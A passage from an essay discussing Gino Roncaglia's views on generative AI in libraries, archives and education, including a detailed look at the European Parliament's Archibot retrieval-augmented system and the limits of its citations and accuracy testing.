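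The comparison with Wittgenstein supports only part of Roncaglia's claim. In the *Philosophical Investigations* a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings him one, so the use of the word includes the work the two men are doing. A collection of texts contains the words people wrote around "slab", which are one part of its use, but not the slab itself or the builder's need for it.

Roncaglia accepts much of what remains of the parrot argument. He wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT doesn't understand texts as people do and has neither consciousness nor intentionality, though he added that nobody has a clear account of these in humans either. He thought it unjustified and misleading to attribute human-like intelligence or intentions to such systems. The forum essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reaches a compatible conclusion, that critics have refuted the argument on some readings but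 that other readings are still valid. Bender has not softened her position. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she classes LLMs among machines that generate "synthetic media" and denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies.

For a reader who wants reliable knowledge, accountability matters more than how we define semantics. An LLM could represent the meaning of every word in "Albert Ducrocq was born in 1931" and still be wrong, with nobody to answer for the mistake. An organisation could accept responsibility for what its model writes without settling whether the model understands anything.

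### Intelligence and the grey box

Roncaglia returned to these questions in *Filosofia dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which covers topics from the Turing test to consciousness and ethics. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine counts as intelligent if an examiner who exchanges written messages with it can't tell it from a person. The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 with the case of a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by looking up symbols in a manual. People outside would think he understood Chinese. In a footnote to the 2023 article, Roncaglia supposes that Turing would have replied that the room as a whole, man and manual together, speaks Chinese.

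Roncaglia doesn't think there is a simple yes or no answer to whether LLMs are intelligent. In October 2026 he told Corriere del Ticino that intelligence has many aspects and degrees, and that general agreement on its definition is impossible. He also said that LLMs don't work like the human brain. Evolution has prepared a child's brain for language, whereas an LLM starts from an undifferentiated network, which probably explains why it needs far more examples than a child does.

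In 2023 he had put more weight on a possible resemblance, suggesting that statistical processes might play a part in human language too. He noted that the best programs for identifying an anonymous author rely on how often short sequences of characters occur. Their success is weak evidence, because a regular pattern in a finished text doesn't show how the writer produced it. His two positions are compatible if brains and LLMs share some low-level processes but learn in different ways.

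Roncaglia's phrase "grey box", from his 2024 conversation with Vivarelli, fits the Ducrocq example well. Engineers know how softmax works, and anyone can repeat the calculation with a pocket calculator. Engineers also know the general role of weights, embeddings and activation functions (the rules that determine how strongly each artificial neuron responds). But the score of 2 for 1921 would come from a vast number of weights acting together, and knowing the rule for each neuron doesn't explain why 1921 scored higher than 1920.

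Roncaglia considers interpretation indispensable because of this gap between mechanism and behaviour. He means above all philosophical interpretation, which begins by defining "understanding" before asking whether a machine has it. That can clarify the debate about stochastic parrots, but a librarian who needs to verify a date will still have to find a document.

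## Can the two models be combined, and does that restore the sources?

For archives, Roncaglia assigns the architect to look after the documents and the oracle to make new content from them. In the passage that Turbanti quotes, the architect's order reflects the organisation that produced the documents. A letter from a parliamentary committee, for example, stays with that committee's papers, so a reader can tell who needed it and why. The oracle doesn't need this order, though Roncaglia adds that the order is welcome.

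Roncaglia hopes for a similar arrangement with personal memories. People now leave behind more photographs, messages and app data than anyone could go through. He suggests that generative AI could let users question such a collection in ordinary language, without imitating the person who left it. Somebody would still have to decide how to describe, preserve and protect the data.

This division of labour doesn't restore provenance by itself. Someone has to link the new content back to the archive, and Roncaglia recommends retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for this.

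### Machine-made descriptions

Roncaglia predicts that generative AI will produce metadata for large, disordered collections, which would mean that it does part of the architect's work. Italian libraries were testing related ideas with other kinds of software before his book came out. In 2022 the National Central Library in Florence began adapting Annif, an automatic indexing toolkit from the National Library of Finland, to Italian. According to the congress abstracts from AIB, the prototype returned relevant subject terms, at least in fields with enough training data. But the trial also showed that Italy lacked much of what is needed to train such software. The library responded with a project for a shared vocabulary of subject terms in RDF, the semantic web's format.

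The European Parliament's archives also use automatic indexing. *Future-proofing archives in the digital age* (Delépine, 2025) explains that the software assigns subject terms from EuroVoc, the EU's multilingual thesaurus, which was compiled by people. Automation of this kind could reduce the labour cost that held back the semantic web, but an architect still has to choose the categories. It also makes wrong labels as easy to produce as right ones. A document with the wrong label may never turn up in a search, so somebody has to check at least a sample.

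### Librarians in science fiction

Roncaglia insists that the book's chapters on science fiction are as serious as the rest. In Asimov's *Foundation* cycle, a library and an encyclopedia preserve knowledge while a galactic empire declines. The encyclopedia depends on the library, and in the later volumes, cuts to the library's funding weaken the empire. The oracle in these books is psychohistory, an imaginary science that uses statistics to predict the behaviour of whole societies.

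In *Snow Crash*, the Library of Congress has become a huge private database, and virtual assistants have replaced its librarians. The main assistant says at first that it can't speculate or be ironic, but it gradually seems to acquire both abilities.

The novel *The Virtual Librarian* comes closest to the collaboration Roncaglia wants. Readers put on a headset and sensor gloves to enter a digital library. Its librarian is a program that starts out as little more than a search engine. As it learns, it begins to take unpredictable positions and make errors, which Turbanti's account of the book likens to hallucinations. In the novel, this happens because the program and the human researchers aren't collaborating, and they then begin an exchange.

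A novelist can decide that collaboration solves the problem, but with a real LLM, working with researchers helps only if they have something to check the answers against. Roncaglia draws the modest conclusion from the three stories that libraries should study possible uses of generative AI.

### How RAG works at the European Parliament

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies documents that an LLM's answer can be checked against. The software searches a collection before the LLM answers and adds the passages it finds to the context, so the LLM doesn't depend only on what it learned in training. In 2024 Roncaglia told Vivarelli that RAG was the most significant line of research for combining the two models. The project that had most impressed him was at the archives of the European Parliament.

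The Parliament's system is called Archibot, or "Ask the EP Archives". It uses Claude, an LLM made by the American company Anthropic, which announced the collaboration in October 2024, as Euronews (2024) reported. Delépine, who works at the archives, describes the process in detail:

1. **Split.** Software divides each document into overlapping chunks of about 300 tokens, roughly a long paragraph. The overlap makes it less likely that a cut will separate two sentences that belong together. A chunk can still lose its context, for instance if it says "the President objected" and the President's name is two pages earlier.
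2. **Index.** A multilingual model turns each chunk into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A database stores this with the text and with metadata such as the title, reference number and year. If a scanner has misread a name in an old typescript, the mistake enters the index too.
3. **Retrieve.** A keyword search finds the 10 best results for the user's question, and a search by embedding finds the 20 best. Either can miss the right passage.
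4. **Re-rank.** The software merges the 30 results, scores them again for relevance and keeps at most eight. Each must score more than 40% of the highest score.
5. **Generate.** Claude writes an answer from these passages, with the temperature set to zero. It can still misread a passage or add something from its training.
6. **Cite.** The user receives references to the documents. A reference may lead to a real document that doesn't support the sentence beside it.

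The search by embedding compares the question with each chunk by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

```
similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)
```

Here *q* is the embedding of the question and *d* is that of the chunk. If embeddings had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A chunk at (4, −3) would score zero. The model is multilingual, so passages with similar meanings should get similar numbers even in different languages. A user can therefore ask a question in Maltese and find an untranslated French document from 1965. The keyword search is useful for names, because different names may have similar embeddings.

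The re-ranking rule keeps chunks that score more than 40% of the best chunk's score, so the best chunk passes even when it is irrelevant. If the best chunk scores 0.9, the others need more than 0.36. But if the archive contains nothing relevant and the best chunk scores only 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.04. Unless another check removes them, Claude then has to answer from irrelevant passages.

The limit of eight chunks also matters, because they contain about 2,400 tokens, or a few pages. That is enough to identify who spoke in a particular debate, but not to count how often the Parliament discussed fishing between 1960 and 1980. A user would need to get that count by querying structured data of the kind Wikidata offers, which is the architect's method alone.

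### Does the cited document support the answer?

If the software copies its references from the database, RAG can prevent inventions such as Leonardo's essay on electricity, because every document it lists exists. But the answer may still misreport their contents, so Delépine's claim that RAG avoids hallucination by grounding answers in archival sources is too strong. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*, an article about systems like Archibot, describes RAG more cautiously as an attempt, not always successful, to keep answers close to the sources.

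An audit of citations therefore has to compare each statement with the passage cited for it. Suppose an answer contains ten statements, eight have a reference, and six of those references support their statements. Counting references would give a score of 80%, but only 60% of the statements have support. A reader who checks one reference and finds it sound has learned little about the other seven.

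Neither of the two published measures of Archibot's success addresses this, and a system could do well on both while giving wrong answers. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* advertises an 80% reduction in the time needed to search and analyse documents. EIPA's *Unlocking European Parliament cultural heritage archives* says that the archive project will judge its success by the number of searches people make.

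The Parliament did run a small accuracy test, in which the archives put thirty questions in French to Claude and to Amazon's LLM Titan. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) obtained the documents through an access request and published its criticisms in *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025). When asked for the name of a first president, Claude answered "Robert Schuman 7". ICCL suggests that this is the address of a Brussels café, which Claude had memorised.

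The example is less clear than ICCL makes it. ICCL says the question was about the European Commission, then in the next sentence says it was about the European Parliament. The Commission's first president was Walter Hallstein, so Schuman would be wrong. But Schuman was the first president of the assembly that became the Parliament, so if the question was about the Parliament, only the "7" is a mistake. The "7" might be a stray source number, since systems of this kind often number the passages they use.

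In any case, thirty questions would be too few to show that a system is reliable enough for an archive, though they could reveal a very bad one. A system that gets one answer in twenty wrong still has about a one-in-five chance of answering all thirty correctly (0.95 to the power of 30 is 0.21).

ICCL concludes that nobody should use LLMs where accuracy matters. Roncaglia takes almost the opposite view, valuing RAG because it brings generative AI into fields where precision is vital. How much an error matters depends largely on the user. The Parliament told ICCL that it expected researchers, archivists and historians to use Archibot, but it opened the tool to everyone. A historian will probably open the cited document, whereas a pupil in a hurry may well stop at the answer. For the historian, Archibot is a better search engine, and an error in its summary wastes a few minutes.

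Users also need to know what the system has searched. Roncaglia speaks of more than 100,000 documents, while Anthropic advertises 2.1 million. The European Parliament reports over two million for its dashboard, the wider search site that includes Archibot. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history* reports that Archibot bases its answers on 75,000 quality-checked files. The larger figures probably count the documents people can find through the dashboard, and the smaller ones count those Claude can draw on. Someone who believes that Archibot covers two million documents may take a missing answer as evidence that the Parliament never discussed the subject.

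The same article objects to the invitation to "ask the archives", because the phrase suggests that documents can answer for themselves. Officials decided what to write down, archivists decided what to keep and digitise, and software then selected eight chunks, yet one user on LinkedIn praised Archibot for offering history that is "not intermediated". The article suggests calling the result a "document synthesis" instead of an answer. At the 2023 librarians' congress, Ridi went further and asked that users be able to understand and change the search strategies a system applies for them.

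Carmona Aguirre and Sanchez Rivera, in *From Valparaíso to Latin America*, report that the Parliament's Archibot inspired a project at Chile's Chamber of Deputies, and they emphasise its verifiable citations. Such citations are an improvement over an LLM working alone, though someone still has to check them.

### The oracle at the reference desk

Roncaglia has tested the idea in his own field. In the 2023 book, by Turbanti's account, he held that generative AI could not yet run a bibliographic information service but might do so in future. Roncaglia (2025), in *Verso il reference generativo?*, was more optimistic. He asked several LLMs to recommend books and articles to a reader, a task librarians often face, and found that they could produce accurate suggestions.

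He says this result depends on someone choosing the LLM carefully, configuring it and using it with expertise. Detailed instructions help, as does assigning the LLM a role, such as reference librarian. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, also help, but a connection to traditional search tools matters most. He doesn't think AI can replace the wide range of skills librarians have.

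One worked example can show that accurate recommendations are possible, but not how often a typical reader would get them. If good recommendations require a skilled user, they help librarians more than the readers who most need help. It is easy to check in a catalogue whether a recommended book exists. Judging whether it suits the reader takes longer and has always been the harder part of recommending books.

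Researchers in Turin have built a library version of RAG called BiblioRAG, as part of a project with Roma Tre and Sapienza universities. The prototype connects catalogue metadata, texts and AI-generated content. Vivarelli, in *Leggere in biblioteca* (2026), describes it as both "deterministic" and "probabilistic", which is close to Roncaglia's pairing of architect and oracle. Vivarelli wants such a system because some library users search for a book they need while others browse the shelves until something interests them, and catalogues work well only for the first group. A system that responds to vague requests in ordinary language could help the browsers, for whom an imperfect suggestion does little harm.

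### Who looks after the sources?

RAG depends on a collection that someone else maintains. Public money pays for the European Parliament's archivists, whether or not anyone reads the documents directly. Wikipedia is more vulnerable to losing direct readers, because volunteers write and correct it, and many of them begin as readers.

Developers already use Wikipedia to train LLMs, and Turbanti sees this as a first sign of the encyclopedia that Roncaglia imagines, which would combine generative AI with structured data. But a person who gets Ducrocq's date of birth from an LLM doesn't open his Wikipedia entry, so they can't notice a mistake in it, follow its references or add a missing book. If enough people stopped visiting Wikipedia, its errors would last longer, and the LLMs that rely on it would repeat them.

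How serious this is depends on where editors come from. A small group of committed contributors could keep Wikipedia going with far fewer casual readers, but specialised entries like the one on Ducrocq depend on the occasional visitor who knows the subject. Links to sources help only if people follow them. Asimov's library began to decline when it lost funding, and Wikipedia could decline in a similar way if it lost visitors, even while more people than ever used its content.

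### Common ground in schools

Roncaglia's warning to Imminent that "the oracle must not destroy the architect" is about schools. Generative AI can adapt lessons to each student's interests and way of learning, and he thinks this often makes teaching more effective. The danger is that students end up on "remote islands". If one pupil learned about the French Revolution entirely through music and another entirely through economics, both might learn a lot but struggle to discuss it with each other, and their teacher would find it hard to compare their progress. Roncaglia wants shared standards because a society needs people who can understand one another and negotiate.

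His own evidence complicates the argument. In the same interview he compares countries whose students do best in international tests. Singapore has a single textbook for each subject and level, while he says the Nordic systems use no textbooks at all. In his account, the successful systems all give teachers high standing, and their students like going to school, usually citing personal interests as the reason. A common architecture of materials therefore can't be essential to good results, and personalisation may even help. His warning holds better for the goals of education than for its methods, since Nordic and Singaporean students can sit the same test only because people have agreed what it should measure.

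Tests are also where generative AI causes schools the most immediate trouble. An LLM can write a competent essay, so teachers can no longer reliably judge from a written assignment what a student has learned. Roncaglia wants schools to stop relying on written tests alone but keep assessment, which lets both teacher and student see whether the teaching is working.

Roncaglia has also worked on ReadTwinning, a European project that uses personalisation to bring students together. He calls it a kind of "Tinder for education". It uses questionnaires and recommendation algorithms to put students with similar interests into reading groups of two or three, sometimes across schools or countries, and the students then have to read and discuss the same book.
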